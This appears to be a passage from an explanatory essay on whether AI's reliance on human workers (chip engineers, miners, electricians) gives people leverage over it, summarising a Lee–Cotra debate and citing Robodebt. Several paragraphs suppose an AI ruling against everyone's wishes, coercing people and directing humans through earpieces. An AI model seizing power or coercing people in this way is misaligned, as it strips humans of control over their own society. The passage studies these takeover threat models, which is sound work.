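Lee argues that physical technology always takes longer than people expect. Six years before the discussion, he wrote about delivery robots that seemed to work well and be about to spread everywhere, but they still haven't. Human hands are extremely sensitive, and a body can work for decades while healing small injuries, whereas a robot whose elbow fails every week is not worth buying. Lee also expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job and pay someone to do the rest, because that is cheaper than building a robot that does everything. A mine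 in Chile would still need somebody on site. Much of what chip workers know isn't in any textbook, and he suspects that if they all vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart their factories.

Cotra replies that software limits robots more than hardware does, and that AI is quickly improving the software. Companies have a strong incentive to train AI to do the work of chip factories, since demand for chips exceeds supply. A very capable AI might also learn an unfamiliar job by reading and experimenting, or invent a different technology that doesn't need humanlike robots. Recent progress in AI supports Cotra's view of robot software, but it is much weaker evidence about mines and motors. Both would revise their forecasts depending on how fast robots become cheaper, more numerous and more skilful.

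### How much leverage does this give people?

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people, and wants researchers to measure and track the number. An AI that tried to rule against everyone's wishes would currently need those people to keep working. If it needed only a few thousand, it might get by with volunteers and people it could coerce. Lee doubts the number will fall that low before robots can do nearly everything.

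This leverage is real, but using it requires many people to refuse together. Miners, electricians and chip engineers live in different countries and work for wages, and most of them probably don't think of their jobs as a check on AI. Refusing would also do more harm as society came to rely on AI. If hospitals, farms and payment systems could not run without it, cutting its power would hurt people first. Society could become this dependent on AI well before AI could operate without human workers.

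People could also lose control earlier for political reasons. Lee thinks a decade or more before robots can fully replace people, an AI could in theory make all of a society's high-level decisions while humans with cameras and earpieces carried out its instructions. Lee hopes people would not put up with this, but they might if the AI's owners and the government benefited from it and paid everyone well. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people could be permanently disempowered and still materially prosperous, in which case fewer might want to resist.

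Robodebt is a warning against relying on AI's need for human labour to take back decisions. The software depended on people for everything from electricity to debt collection, but this gave no leverage to the 433,000 people wrongly accused of owing money, because they weren't the workers it needed. Most of those workers kept working.
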